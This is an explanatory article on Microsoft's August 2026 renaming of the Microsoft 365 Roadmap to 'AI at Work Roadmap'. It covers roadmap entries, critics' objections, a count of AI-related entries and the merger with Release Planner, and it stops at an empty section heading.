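# Microsoft's renaming of the Microsoft 365 Roadmap to "AI at Work Roadmap"

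## The Microsoft 365 Roadmap and its change of name

The Microsoft 365 Roadmap is a public web page on which Microsoft lists features that it plans to add to Microsoft 365 or has recently added. Microsoft 365 is the company's subscription bundle of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and related services, which it formerly sold as Office 365. On August 25, 2026, Microsoft renamed the page "AI at Work Roadmap". By late November, it had changed the page's heading to "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap".

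Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants, including a paid one that works inside the Microsoft 365 apps. Microsoft also offers agents, which are AI software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. Microsoft's *The New Benchmark for AI Progress* (2026) describes employees handing over "entire projects and recurring activities" to agents.

Anyone can read the roadmap for free without logging in. Microsoft (2026) lists its intended readers as IT professionals, business decision makers and anyone else interested. Administrators, who manage an organisation's Microsoft 365 accounts, settings and updates, depend on it most. They need advance notice because Microsoft runs much of Microsoft 365 as an online service and keeps changing it, and some changes are switched on by default.

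At the end of June, for example, Ohio State University (2026) told its staff about several coming changes to Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat. Users would be able to connect a meeting to an existing task plan. Microsoft would turn this feature on by default and finish delivering it by the end of August. It was also retiring Together mode, a way of displaying the people in a meeting. An IT department that learns of such changes two months ahead has time to correct its guides and prepare its help desk.

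### One entry from start to finish

Each feature on the roadmap has an entry with an ID number, title, short description, product, status and estimated dates. Tags show which devices and which type of cloud service the feature is for. Government customers, for example, use separate versions of Microsoft's cloud. Readers can search by ID or keyword and filter the list by product, status and other properties.

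Entry 488800 concerns Teams. When an employee's laptop joins the organisation's Wi-Fi, the feature lets Teams update the employee's work location to show the building. Microsoft (2025) created the entry on April 9, 2025, and it eventually passed through all three of the statuses that Microsoft uses:

- **In development:** Microsoft is building and testing the feature. Customers in a preview programme may already have it.
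- **Rolling out:** the first customers are receiving the feature, but some of those due to get it are still waiting.
- **Launched:** the feature is available to "all applicable customers", which leaves out anyone whose subscription or type of cloud does not include it.

An entry can also have two kinds of date. "Preview available" is when customers can try an unfinished version. The status stays at "In development" during a preview because Microsoft may still change the feature. "Rollout start" is when the finished version begins to reach customers broadly. Entry 488800 never had a preview date. The change history in *Microsoft Teams* (2025), from the tracking service cloudscout.one, shows that the entry's rollout date moved repeatedly. The table combines that history with later copies of the entry.

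| Date of change | What Microsoft changed in entry 488800 |
|---|---|
| May 28–29, 2025 | New title and description; web version dropped; rollout moved from June to July 2025 |
| June 27, 2025 | Rollout moved to September 2025 |
| August 29, 2025 | Rollout moved to October 2025 |
| September 12, 2025 | Rollout moved to December 2025 |
| October 24, 2025 | New description: off by default, administrators decide |
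| November 17, 2025 | Rollout moved to January 2026 |
| December 3, 2025 | Rollout moved to February 2026 |
| January 22, 2026 | Rollout moved to March 2026 |
| Late February 2026 | Rollout moved to April 2026 |
| By June 10, 2026 | Rollout now June 2026; status "Rolling out" |
| June 25, 2026 | Status "Launched" |

The feature arrived a year later than first planned, after at least nine postponements. Microsoft listed it as "In development" on June 3, 2026, and as "Launched" about three weeks later.

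The description also changed substantively. In May 2025 Microsoft wrote that Teams "will automatically set" a user's location. By October the entry described the feature as off by default, with administrators deciding whether to enable it. The final text adds that users can always choose whether to share the information. Windows Central's *Microsoft omits controversial workplace check-in feature from June Teams roundup* reports that people had objected to a tool that could let a boss see where they were, and that Microsoft responded with a clarification and a delay. An administrator who had read the entry only once, in the spring of 2025, would have had the wrong date and a wrong idea of who controlled the feature. The launched entry still describes the feature as something Teams "will soon be able to" do.

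One feature that drew public criticism is hardly a fair sample of the whole list, but Microsoft does not promise that other entries will change less. On its *AI at Work Roadmap* page, Microsoft calls the release dates estimates and warns that "All information is subject to change." It also says it may remove entries for features that it cancels or postpones. In October 2025, for instance, cloudscout.one (2025) recorded that the description of a planned mobile printing feature now began with a notice that Microsoft was removing the item as "no longer accurate".

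A rollout date that is right for customers in general can also be wrong for a particular one. Some organisations opt for Targeted release, which gives them changes before the standard release. Where Microsoft offered that option, the rollout date on the August page was the start of the early release, so everyone else had to wait longer. The independent *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer*, a site for searching the same data, carries a warning that a roadmap status does not confirm that a given organisation has the feature, has switched it on or has a licence for it.

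### The Message Center

For closer planning, administrators use the Message Center, the part of Microsoft's administrator site where the company announces changes to customers. Its notices often refer to a roadmap entry by number but contain more practical detail than the roadmap does.

The notice for the Wi-Fi feature is an example. A public copy, itelio's *Microsoft Teams* (2026), has the rollout starting in early June 2026 and finishing by late June, whereas the roadmap gave only the month. Microsoft also explained in the notice that administrators had to turn the feature on and match the organisation's Wi-Fi networks to its buildings. Teams would ignore connections made after an employee's working hours and clear the location when those hours ended. The roadmap entry left out these last two facts, which anyone answering questions from worried employees would have needed.

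Office Watch's *AI at Work Roadmap* (2026), an article from an independent site about Microsoft Office, calls the Message Center more authoritative than the roadmap, which it compares to a long-range weather forecast. The Wi-Fi case only partly supports this, since the Message Center notice was more precise and useful but its dates also slipped. The first version of the notice (Microsoft, 2025) gave a planned start of late June 2025, and later versions moved it to early April 2026, then early May, then early June. The roadmap is better for seeing what may be coming over the next few months, and the Message Center is better for working out what to do about it.

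### The renaming in August 2026

Microsoft announced the roadmap's new name on August 25, 2026, in Message Center notice MC1461528. The original requires an administrator login, but two independent sites have published copies. One reproduces the notice in full (Microsoft, 2026). The other, DeltaPulse's *Microsoft 365 Roadmap is becoming the AI at Work Roadmap* (2026), also gives the publication time, 15:17 UTC, and lists no later revisions. The two texts match, down to a misprint ("panding") in the same sentence, so they very likely reproduce what administrators saw.

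According to the notice, the new name took effect that same day. Microsoft presented the change as a way to give customers a single place to follow its products. Customers did not need to take immediate action and could keep using the roadmap as before, but Microsoft recommended that they update bookmarks, training materials and internal documents that used the old name.

The help page changed early, possibly first. Its new version is timestamped 11:42 UTC on August 25, about three and a half hours before the notice. On the roadmap, the new name replaced the old one in the page title and headings. The web address stayed the same, so existing bookmarks still worked. The filters and the three statuses also stayed the same. Readers could still subscribe to updates through an RSS feed, download the list as a spreadsheet file, or connect AI software to the roadmap through an MCP server, which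 lets such software query Microsoft's release information.

Microsoft changed the page's title but missed the summary it supplies for search engines, which still used the name "The Microsoft 365 Roadmap".

Some reports date the renaming to August 27. Windows Latest (2026), a news site about Microsoft's products, reported that day that the company had quietly announced the change "earlier today". A brief Chinese report, DoNews' *微软将Microsoft 365路线图更名为AI at Work路线图* (2026), gives the same date. DoNews labels the text as automatically generated by an AI model, so it does little to confirm the date, but it does mention that the Chinese version of the page still had the old name.

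Copies of the notice show that Microsoft announced the change on August 25. The later date probably reflects when reporters noticed the new headings. It may also reflect a delay in updating the site, since Office Watch reports that Microsoft announced the change on the 25th and completed it on the site by the 27th. It is less certain whether the main heading changed on the 25th or the 27th.

Copilot was probably in the monthly webinar's name before the renaming, although Windows Latest described the event as a Microsoft 365 Roadmap webinar that had taken the new name along with the page. Microsoft listed the August session as part of a "Microsoft 365 Copilot Roadmap" series. Two undated Microsoft banners also have Copilot in the title. The one above Microsoft's *Copilot agent overview* advertises the "Microsoft 365 Copilot Roadmap Webinar", and the one above its *Copilot innovation and roadmap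 briefing* advertises the "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap Webinar". The shorter title contains the name that the whole roadmap had by late November.

The webinar may also have used the phrase "AI at Work" before the roadmap did. Microsoft scheduled the August session, titled "AI at Work Webinar", for 9 a.m. Pacific time on August 25, less than an hour after the notice appeared. People need to register for such an event beforehand, so the invitations almost certainly went out before the notice. The session's handout, Microsoft's *AI at Work Roadmap* (2026), uses the full name but is dated only "August 2026". The earliest firmly dated use of the full name is on the help page, on the morning of August 25.

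That handout covers Copilot, Copilot Studio (a tool for building agents) and Dynamics 365 (software for sales, finance and operations). Dynamics 365 is one of Microsoft's business applications, which until then had their own roadmap on a separate site, Release Planner. Microsoft's notice also named two other business applications, Power Platform (tools for building apps and automations) and Dataverse (the data store beneath them). New entries for all three were to start appearing on the renamed roadmap in September 2026. Until they did, the AI at Work Roadmap was the same list of Microsoft 365 features as before the name change.

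## Microsoft's reasons and the critics' objections

Microsoft argued in its August 25 notice to administrators that the renamed page would be "a single destination" for upcoming features in Microsoft 365, Copilot, agents and "related AI-powered experiences". Once the business applications joined the list in September, customers would be able to follow them alongside the company's office software and AI products.

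A combined list would help customers who use products from different Microsoft lines together. Suppose a company builds an agent that looks up orders in Dynamics 365 and answers its sales staff in Teams. A change to either product could break the agent. Previously, the company's administrator had to follow Dynamics 365 on Release Planner and Teams on the Microsoft 365 Roadmap. With the combined list, the administrator can run one search, subscribe to one feed and download one spreadsheet.

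Some products are also hard to assign to one list. The independent *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer* has a filter for business applications, which covers the products from the old Release Planner "plus Copilot Studio". Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents, so it could reasonably go with Copilot or with the business applications, and Microsoft does not have to choose if there is only one list.

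Microsoft also argued that the change would not inconvenience customers. It promised "no changes to how customers access, use, or consume roadmap information" and said that existing planning routines could continue. This was a fair description for people who already used the Microsoft 365 Roadmap, but less fair for users of Release Planner, who would have to get used to a different site. In the same notice, Microsoft advised customers to review, "as your organization transitions", their links to Release Planner and to the half-yearly documents that describe planned features for the business applications.

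Microsoft also has a separate list, Azure Updates, for its cloud platform, Azure, so the roadmap is not a single destination for all of its product updates. Microsoft mentions the Azure list separately in its guide to the roadmap.

### Why "AI"?

Microsoft made two decisions in August: to merge the lists and to put "AI" in the name. Its notice argues only for the merger.

The merger gives Microsoft a reason to drop the old name. Dynamics 365 is not part of Microsoft 365, so a page that covers both could use a broader title. But many broader titles would have worked, including "Product Roadmap", which already appears in the menu of the roadmap page that Microsoft published under the August name.

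The closest Microsoft came to giving a reason for "AI" in the new name was in the wording of its notice. According to the summary at the top, the renaming centralises "AI-powered innovation tracking", and the phrase "related AI-powered experiences" implies that Microsoft 365 is one of those experiences. Microsoft may well see all its workplace software that way, but it did not say so or explain why customers should.

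Microsoft's other texts do not explain the new name. In its guide, which it updated with the new name on the day of the renaming, Microsoft still tells readers that the roadmap will help them "take full advantage of your Microsoft 365 subscription" and still describes the product filter as a list of Microsoft 365 products. Under the roadmap's new heading, Microsoft promised innovations "from core apps to Copilot", so it did acknowledge that the list includes ordinary office software.

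Microsoft does not appear to have explained the choice since, but an executive's job title may show where the phrase came from. Microsoft's *As AI reshapes work, the smartest companies reshape themselves*, an article that looks back on 2025, gives Jared Spataro's title as "CMO of AI at Work" (CMO stands for chief marketing officer). If Microsoft already called part of its business "AI at Work", the roadmap may have taken the name of the group that markets the products on it. That is a guess, but it would explain why Microsoft felt no need to defend the phrase.

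### Six articles, fewer independent opinions

At least six articles criticised the renaming. Several of them draw on one another, so their agreement counts for less than the number suggests.

Windows Latest published the earliest report, Mayank Parmar's *Microsoft's latest AI rebrand beats its own history of terrible rebrands* (2026), shortly after midnight UTC on August 27. It mixes news with Parmar's own opinion. About five and a half hours later, the German technology site WinFuture published a news report by Christian Kahle, *Microsofts schlimmste Umbenennung* ("Microsoft's worst renaming", 2026), which credits Windows Latest with the story but also links to Microsoft's notice.

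The French site Developpez.com published *La dernière refonte de marque de Microsoft autour de l'IA*. The first sentence of its headline is nearly a translation of Parmar's, so the article was very probably based on his. The second sentence is harsher, calling the new name an act of marketing desperation.

Usama Jawad wrote an editorial for Neowin, another technology news site. Sean Endicott followed in the week of the renaming with an opinion article in Windows Central, *I can't believe Microsoft is this desperate to push AI*. Endicott says he will "echo some of the same thoughts" as Jawad but doesn't say which ones, so any point they both make should count once.

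Office Watch published its article, which mixes commentary with practical advice, on September 1. The article cites none of the other five and is probably the most independent of the group, but it appeared five days after the first report, and Office Watch's staff could easily have read the others.

All of these writers reacted to the same short notice and web page. Endicott, WinFuture and Office Watch quote no one at Microsoft and no administrators. Their articles are good evidence of what people who write about Microsoft thought of the name, but weak evidence of what administrators thought, because the writers were mostly predicting how administrators would be affected.

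### An inaccurate name

Endicott makes this objection at greatest length. He accepts that the roadmap includes AI features but says it also lists thousands that have nothing to do with AI, and he cites five recent entries, including breakout rooms in Teams. He allows that such features might contain AI-written code or use AI in the background, but he doubts that anyone would call them AI features for that reason.

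In WinFuture, Kahle partly defends the new name, calling it "not entirely unfounded" (in German) because, he says, practically all new features now rest on AI. This is the best defence of the name from any of the critics, and Microsoft itself did not make it. But Kahle gives no figures or examples, and whether he is right depends on what "rest on AI" means. If it means that AI does something for the user, Endicott's examples seem to refute him. If it includes any feature that programmers built with help from AI, the claim may be true, but it would also be true of much other software, and "AI" would tell readers very little about what is on this list.

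Parmar notes that the name doesn't suit the "basic" subscriptions that Microsoft sells without AI. Customers who have chosen one of those must now look for news of their software on a page named after AI.

Office Watch also objects to "at work", saying the phrase makes the roadmap look like a list for businesses when it also covers products used by consumers and in education. Microsoft could reply that the phrase describes the readers. Its notice lists the affected groups as administrators, IT professionals, change managers and technology decision-makers, all of whom use the roadmap for their jobs. Still, someone with a personal subscription who wants to know what is coming to Word would have little reason to look on a page called "AI at Work".

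There is some evidence that people misread the change as the critics feared. WinFuture said Microsoft would use the page to collect all the AI innovations in its Office range, although it also called the page the platform for all product news. Developpez.com said the aim was to gather all AI-related innovations in one place for professional users. The page actually lists planned features whether or not they involve AI. The two sites may have got the idea from the wording of Microsoft's notice rather than from the name. Either way, Microsoft's presentation gave the wrong impression to people who write about technology for a living, and ordinary customers would probably be just as likely to misunderstand it.

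### A page that is harder to find and use

Parmar complains that people who want to know what is coming to Microsoft 365 would search for "Microsoft 365 Roadmap", but Microsoft now expects them to search for something else. WinFuture warns that people could have trouble finding the page on the first try. Kahle points out that the old name made it immediately clear which products the page covered.

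This is a reasonable worry about people who have never used the roadmap, but it applies much less to existing users. Their bookmarks still worked, as even the otherwise scathing Office Watch acknowledged.

Searching for the old name probably also still led people to the right page, partly because Microsoft had not finished renaming it. Search engines use clues such as a page's summary and web address. Microsoft had left the old name in the summary it provided for search engines, and the address contained the words "microsoft-365" and "roadmap".

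Parmar expects the page itself to be a cluttered list that people will have to filter, and he worries about the burden on older IT administrators. WinFuture predicts that someone who only wants to know about Teams or Outlook will also come across many entries about Copilot, agents and other AI products.

WinFuture seems to have the cause wrong, because the entries due in September were for the business applications, not for Copilot. Office Watch is clearer about this. It expects readers who care only about Word, Excel, Outlook or Teams to scroll past many entries about business software.

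The extra clutter therefore comes from the merger and would have appeared under any name. This makes the objection awkward for critics of the name, since the merger is the easiest part of the change to defend. Office Watch complains of the noise but calls the wider coverage "genuinely useful" in the same article. Customers who use both Teams and Dynamics 365 no longer have to visit a second site, but those who use only Teams get a longer list with no added benefit.

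Office Watch objects that the merger did not require a new name. It says Microsoft could have kept calling the page the Microsoft 365 Roadmap and added more products. By Office Watch's own standard, that name would have been inaccurate too once the page included Dynamics 365, but readers looking for Word or Teams would at least have recognised it.

### One more confusing name

Windows Latest and WinFuture both rank the change among Microsoft's worst in their headlines. WinFuture also links to its earlier reports on the subject, including one about a registry someone set up to record Microsoft's many renamings.

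Endicott writes that Microsoft replaced Office, a name known around the world, with Microsoft 365. He calls the 2025 decision to rebrand Microsoft 365 as Microsoft 365 Copilot "baffling," and quotes his colleague Jez Corden, who wrote that Copilot had not earned a place beside products such as Excel and Word. Endicott adds that Microsoft gave the Copilot name to so many services that it eventually had to merge two of them.

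The writer who complains that the names are confusing himself confuses the Microsoft 365 app with the subscription bundle. A headline that WinFuture lists among its earlier stories says the app became Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft kept using "Microsoft 365" for the bundle, as its August notice shows. Since the writer covers these products every day, his mistake lends some support to his complaint.

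Endicott is less critical of the change from Office to Microsoft 365, which he says "at least made sense" because the bundle included software that was not part of Office. The same reasoning would support dropping "Microsoft 365" from a roadmap that was about to include Dynamics 365, but not replacing it with "AI at Work". Endicott asks why Microsoft did not choose "Microsoft 365 Copilot Roadmap", which would at least have reused an existing brand.

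Endicott's suggestion, "Copilot Roadmap," would be more consistent with Microsoft's other names, but it would not meet the objection about accuracy, since breakout rooms are not a Copilot feature either. He recognizes this and says he would still have hated the name. The heading Microsoft was using by late November is very close to his idea, though there is no sign that his article influenced it.

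Office Watch sees the renaming as part of a different pattern, a habit of "renaming things instead of fixing them", and gives a redesigned Copilot icon as another example. The complaint is more about priorities than confusion. It would be stronger if Office Watch had shown that work on names and icons takes staff away from repairs, since the people who choose names probably don't fix Excel.

### Desperation to sell AI

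The most serious accusation concerns Microsoft's motive. Endicott writes that the company is so desperate to prove it is an AI company that it put the AI label on thousands of unrelated features. He suggests, somewhat sarcastically, that measures of AI use will rise if every feature counts as AI. Developpez.com says Microsoft will keep force-feeding Copilot to users even though they have rejected it en masse. Office Watch says the name of a page for administrators now starts with "AI" because of "money and slow uptake", and refers to weak demand for Copilot.

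None of the critics offers direct evidence, such as an internal document or an account from someone who took part in the decision. They infer the motive from the fact that the name fits poorly and that Microsoft badly needs customers for Copilot. The inference is plausible, because Microsoft counts business decision makers among the roadmap's readers, and they can approve the purchase of Copilot licences. Microsoft can easily remind them of the product on a page they consult for other reasons.

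But even if the critics are right about poor sales, that would show only that Microsoft had a reason to promote AI, not that it chose this name for that reason. The marketing chief's job title already included "AI at Work", so the department might have put the phrase on the roadmap even if sales had been good. Office Watch itself wavers between blaming slow uptake and saying the change looks like Microsoft's marketing staff "reaching for something to rename", which suggests idle staff more than panic about sales.

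Calling the name promotional is fair, because Microsoft chose a word that advertises some of the items on the roadmap over one that describes them all. The critics have not shown that Microsoft was "desperate," which is a claim about the company's state of mind.

### Those who did not mind

Some responses were milder. The maker of the *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer* adopted the new name, described the site as "Same family, new source" and worked on making the data easier to search. Office Watch's article is mocking, but much of it is advice on using the page, and it concedes that there is "a little more" to the change than another pointless new name. Other independent sites republished the notice without comment, but they routinely do that with Microsoft's notices, so their silence does not imply approval.

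No one outside Microsoft seems to have argued that "AI at Work Roadmap" was the best available name. Kahle made the most favorable comment of any of these writers, saying that the name was not entirely unfounded.

### Questions of fact

Some of this dispute is about taste and will stay unsettled. Much of it, however, depends on facts that people can check:

- **How many of the roadmap's entries concern AI?** Endicott says that thousands do not. Kahle says that practically all new features do. They cannot both be right unless they mean different things by an AI feature, so any count has to begin with a definition.
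- **Did the merger make the list harder to use?** Microsoft promised that existing routines could continue. Parmar, WinFuture and Office Watch expected administrators to spend more time searching. The answer depends on how many entries Microsoft added after September and how well the filters separate them.
- **Is the new name part of a pattern?** Endicott describes years of confusing changes. Microsoft presented this one as a practical step with a purpose of its own. The company's earlier renamings, and the speed with which it replaced "AI at Work", bear on which description fits better.
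- **Do customers want the AI that Microsoft is promoting?** Office Watch and Developpez.com treat weak demand for Copilot as established. If Microsoft's sales figures show strong demand, the charge of desperation loses its main support.

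## How much of the roadmap is about AI

Endicott says "thousands" of the entries don't involve AI, while Kahle says "practically all" of them do. Counting the entries can test both claims. The only examples in either article are the five that Endicott gave in Windows Central.

### Endicott's five entries

Endicott filtered the roadmap to show entries that Microsoft had added or updated within the past week. He then named these five:

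- support for coordinated meetings, in which several devices in one room join together, on the Android version of Teams Rooms (Microsoft's software for meeting-room equipment)
- managing several inbox rules at once in Outlook
- hiding the organiser's name in the calendar on meeting-room devices
- support for breakout rooms on the Android version of Teams Rooms
- reporting a message or an outside user over security concerns, in the government versions of Teams

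None of the titles mentions AI or suggests a use for it. The five examples show that the roadmap contains entries unrelated to AI, some of them recent.

Endicott's five entries don't show how common entries like them are, because he chose them himself. A writer defending the new name could have picked five Copilot entries just as easily. Endicott does not explain how he chose or how many entries the filter returned, but the total was probably much larger than five. For one week in September 2025, Cloudscout's *2025 CW 37 Microsoft 365 Roadmap changes* (2025) counted 119 changed entries and 27 new ones, and five entries would be about 3% of that total. Three of Endicott's five also concern meeting-room equipment, which is a small part of Microsoft 365.

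Endicott uses the word "thousands" twice and also writes of "a massive number" of features without AI, but he gives no source for either.

### A count of 382 entries

A longer list comes from Planet Technologies, an IT services company that compiles roadmap entries every week. Planet's *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains 382 entries for the week of August 27, 2026, two days after Microsoft announced the new name. Planet does not sort them by whether they involve AI, so counting the AI entries requires a rule for which ones qualify.

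An entry counts as AI here if, according to its title or description, the feature includes Copilot, an agent or some other function of an AI model. Tools for managing AI also count, such as a report on how many employees use Copilot. Entries that mention AI only in passing count as doubtful, and all others count as not AI.

| Entries on Planet's list | Total | AI | Doubtful | Not AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
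| All entries | 382 | 148 (39%) | 17 (4%) | 217 (57%) |
| Titles that begin with "Outlook" | 23 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| ID numbers of 568000 or higher | 56 | 16 | 0 | 40 |

The AI entries range from small conveniences to ambitious products. One lets Copilot explain a selected passage in a PDF on an iPhone. Another uses one company's AI model to draft a research answer and a competitor's model to check it. The entries without AI include emoji shortcuts in the Teams phone app, dragging an appointment to a new time in Outlook, and syncing up to a million files with OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

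A simple search for "Copilot" or "AI" would give a misleading result, partly because it would count doubtful cases. One entry describes a combined inbox for several email accounts and mentions that it works with Copilot. Another is about moving old files to cheaper storage, which Microsoft says will also make Copilot's answers more relevant. A third describes a way for administrators to keep outside AI bots out of meetings. The search would also miss a report on the use of Interpreter, an AI translation agent in Teams, because the entry gives only the product's name.

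Even if all 17 doubtful entries counted as AI, the AI share would be 43%. Most of the list therefore had no stated connection with AI, which supports Endicott's main point. But his five examples give a lopsided picture, since roughly two in five entries did concern AI.

Planet's list has 217 entries without AI, which is enough to say "hundreds" but doesn't confirm "thousands". If the same proportion held for the whole roadmap, it would need about 3,500 entries for 2,000 of them to have nothing to do with AI. That is possible if the roadmap keeps many features that have already launched, but Endicott does not show that it does.

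Kahle's claim that "practically all" new features involve AI fits the roadmap less well. Microsoft appears to number entries roughly in the order it creates them, so the 56 entries with the highest numbers are probably the newest. Only 16 of them (29%) concern AI. Some of the others may use AI without mentioning it in their descriptions, but a great many would have to for Kahle's claim to be true.

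The share of AI entries also varies by product. Outlook's entries are mostly ordinary email and calendar features. All six entries tagged with Excel or PowerPoint concern Copilot, but three of them are duplicates announcing that Microsoft has dropped the same Excel function.

Planet's list includes none of Endicott's five entries, so it is an incomplete copy of the roadmap. About a quarter of its entries are for Purview, Microsoft's software for data protection and legal compliance. Without those, the share that clearly concerns AI would be higher but still below half. Microsoft also sometimes creates separate entries for the same feature in its ordinary and government clouds, and each counts separately here.

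A reader could get a better figure by downloading the roadmap as a spreadsheet (a CSV file), removing the duplicates, drawing a few hundred entries at random and applying the same rule to each title and description. Microsoft's *One always-on roadmap* (2026), the blog post announcing the merger with the business applications, says the download can cover the complete list.

The list has changed since August, so a new count would be worthwhile. Winpro's *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Features*, a page that copies entries from the roadmap's feed, shows ten entries dated November 30, 2026. Five concern AI, two do not, and three are unclear. Three of the five AI entries are for Power Automate, a Power Platform tool for automating routine tasks, so the merger may have raised the share of AI on the roadmap, but ten entries from a single day are far too few to be sure.

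### The announcements at the top of the page

The news Microsoft features above the searchable list gives a very different impression from the entries below it.

In late November, Microsoft listed 37 announcements there, dated from April 27 to November 17, 2026. Nearly all were about AI. Ten announced new models from OpenAI or Anthropic in Copilot, and others introduced versions of Copilot for legal and finance teams. One of the few titles that did not mention an AI product was "2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report". Below the announcements, Microsoft highlighted six features as available and five as coming soon, and all eleven involved AI in some way.

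The name "AI at Work Roadmap" suits the announcements at the top of the page, but not items further down such as emoji shortcuts. A manager who visits occasionally might see little besides the announcements, while an administrator who goes straight to a bookmarked search would hardly notice them.

Of the 37 announcements, 21 date from before August 25. If Microsoft posted them at the time, AI already dominated the top of the page when it was still titled "Microsoft 365 Roadmap". The new name matched what Microsoft was promoting there, but not most of the entries.

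### Whether "at work" is misleading

Microsoft's description of the roadmap contradicts Office Watch's complaint that "at work" wrongly leaves out consumers and schools. While the page still had the August name, Microsoft wrote that it gave dates and descriptions for "commercial features", meaning features of the products it sells to organisations. The entries fit that description, since every one on Planet's list is tagged for the standard cloud that organisations use, a government cloud or both.

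Office Watch is right that the features can also reach home users. According to one entry on Planet's list, Copilot answers about weather, sports and similar subjects are also for people with personal Microsoft accounts. Many improvements to Outlook or OneDrive probably reach home users too. But Microsoft doesn't promise them anything in the roadmap, and they can't rely on its dates. The words "at work" in the new name are a fairly useful warning to home users that Microsoft didn't write the list for them.

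Schools are a harder case because they are organisations too. Planet's list has a few entries for them, including a feature that lets teachers give different groups different material in the same assignment. That is part of a teacher's work, but few people would look for a classroom feature under "AI at Work". The objection has some merit here, but it affects only a handful of entries.

### Whether AI costs extra

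Parmar's objection about "basic" subscriptions, in Windows Latest, rests on his overly broad statement that AI features always require a paid AI licence. Ordinary business subscriptions include Copilot Chat, a more limited version of Microsoft's assistant, at no extra charge, and the roadmap lists improvements to it. aktsmm's *Weekly summary* (2026), a digest of Copilot news, reports that in April 2026 Microsoft marked as launched a roadmap entry for a feature that lets Copilot Chat draw on a user's whole inbox and calendar in Outlook. According to the entry, the feature is for people without the paid licence.

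A few months before the renaming, Microsoft reduced what some of these people get. PUPUWEB's *MC1253858 Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2026) summarises a March notice to organisations with more than 2,000 users that their employees would need the paid licence to keep using Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. Microsoft planned the change for April 15 but moved it to May 16, according to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Changes on May 16, 2026*.

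Smaller organisations received a different notice on the same day. According to the notice, as quoted by the software licensing site SAMexpert, Copilot use in these organisations would fall under "standard access" and people might see messages in the apps about the paid licence. Their employees could still use Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

People who lost Copilot in those apps did not lose all of Microsoft's AI. Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users* lists what its staff and students could still use without the paid licence:

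- AI chat based on information from the web
- agents in the separate Copilot app that create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files
- Copilot in Outlook, with access to the user's inbox and calendar

Parmar was closer to the truth about the more advanced features. In September, Ohio State University's *Fresh features smarter tools* (2026) told staff that they needed the paid licence for AI summaries of Teams meetings, though those without it could still open the recordings and transcripts. Several AI entries on Planet's list also require that licence, including one for turning spoken notes into organised text on a phone.

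The licence has little bearing on whether the name is accurate, since a roadmap can reasonably list features that cost extra, but it matters more for how useful the list is. About two-fifths of the entries on Planet's list concern AI, and a customer without the paid licence can use only some of those. For that customer, the name emphasises features that may require another purchase.

### What an accurate name would require

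If the name "AI at Work Roadmap" has to describe every entry, one entry about breakout rooms is enough to make it inaccurate. Few product names could pass that test. The old Microsoft 365 Roadmap included Edge, Microsoft's free web browser, and Minecraft Education, a version of the video game for schools, and Endicott did not object to that name.

It is more reasonable to expect the name to describe most of the entries, but it did not do so on Planet's August list. Even with every doubtful case included, only 165 of the 382 entries concerned AI, fewer than the 192 needed for a majority. Entries for the business applications may have changed this since then, but Microsoft chose the name before they were added.

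Microsoft could best defend the name by saying it describes where its products are heading. The featured announcements support this. Counting entries also gives an emoji shortcut the same weight as an agent that took a large team a year to build, so AI could take up most of Microsoft's effort while producing a minority of the entries. But the newest entries on Planet's list were less likely to be about AI than the list as a whole. If Microsoft was moving towards AI, that was much easier to see in what it advertised than in the features it was adding.

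People use the roadmap mainly to look up particular features, so its name is better judged by what the roadmap lists than by the company's priorities. Microsoft described the contents more accurately in its blog post about the merger, which said the roadmap would cover its "business applications, productivity, and AI portfolio". Of those three parts, only AI is in the new name.

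## What the larger roadmap means for IT administrators

For IT administrators, the roadmap's merger with Release Planner, the separate site for Microsoft's business applications, made a more lasting difference than the new name. Those who manage several kinds of Microsoft software can now search a single list, but regular users of Release Planner lost planning tools that the roadmap does not fully replace.

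### How Microsoft merged the lists

The merger began almost two months before the renaming. On July 2, 2026, Microsoft moved its roadmap information for Copilot Studio and for its Sales, Finance and Service agents from Release Planner to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap. Microsoft (2026) announced the move the next day in a Message Center notice, saying it was partly meant to make the information easier for AI tools and agents "to discover and consume." Microsoft did not repeat that reason in its August notice about the name.

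Microsoft describes its plan for everything else in *Release Planner Retirement* (2026), a notice it issued on August 25 alongside the one announcing the new name.

| Date in 2026 | What Microsoft did or planned |
|---|---|
| March 18 | Published its last half-yearly plans for the business applications, covering April to September |
| July 2 | Moved Copilot Studio and the Sales, Finance and Service agents to the roadmap |
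| August 25 | Renamed the roadmap and announced the end of Release Planner |
| September | Planned to start publishing new entries for Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Dataverse on the roadmap |
| September to November | Planned to move existing entries with a preview or release date of June 1 or later |
| November 14 | Announced that it had retired Release Planner, a day before the deadline |

When Microsoft updated the notice in November, it did not say whether every eligible entry had moved. The Power Automate entries on Winpro's copy of the feed show that entries for the business applications were arriving by the end of the month.

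The June 1 cut-off split the last half-yearly plan in two. Features that Microsoft had finished by the end of May stayed in the old plans on Microsoft Learn, its documentation site. Administrators still have to look those up there and can rely on the roadmap alone only for newer features.

### Who gains from one list

Microsoft's main argument for the merger was that few organisations use only one of its products. According to *Microsoft moves Copilot agent roadmaps to main planning site*, from the independent training company Collab365 Spaces, most small IT teams rarely checked Release Planner, so they could easily overlook news about agents. After the July move, that news appeared beside updates to Teams and to Exchange, Microsoft's email server.

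Collab365 gives no figures for how often small teams used Release Planner, but the claim is believable because a person who runs every system in a small company has little time for a second roadmap. Collab365 also expected IT departments to get unwelcome questions from managers who browse the list, see agents presented as a normal part of Microsoft 365, and ask why IT isn't using them.

The larger list can also make news harder to find for people who used to find it easily. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft ends Power Platform release waves* (2026) warns that readers are more likely to miss updates to Power Apps, a tool for building simple business apps, among unrelated entries unless they filter the list. Critics of the renaming mostly worried that Office users would have to scroll past Dynamics 365 entries, but Power Apps specialists now also have to scroll past entries for Outlook and Teams.

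### What users of Release Planner lost

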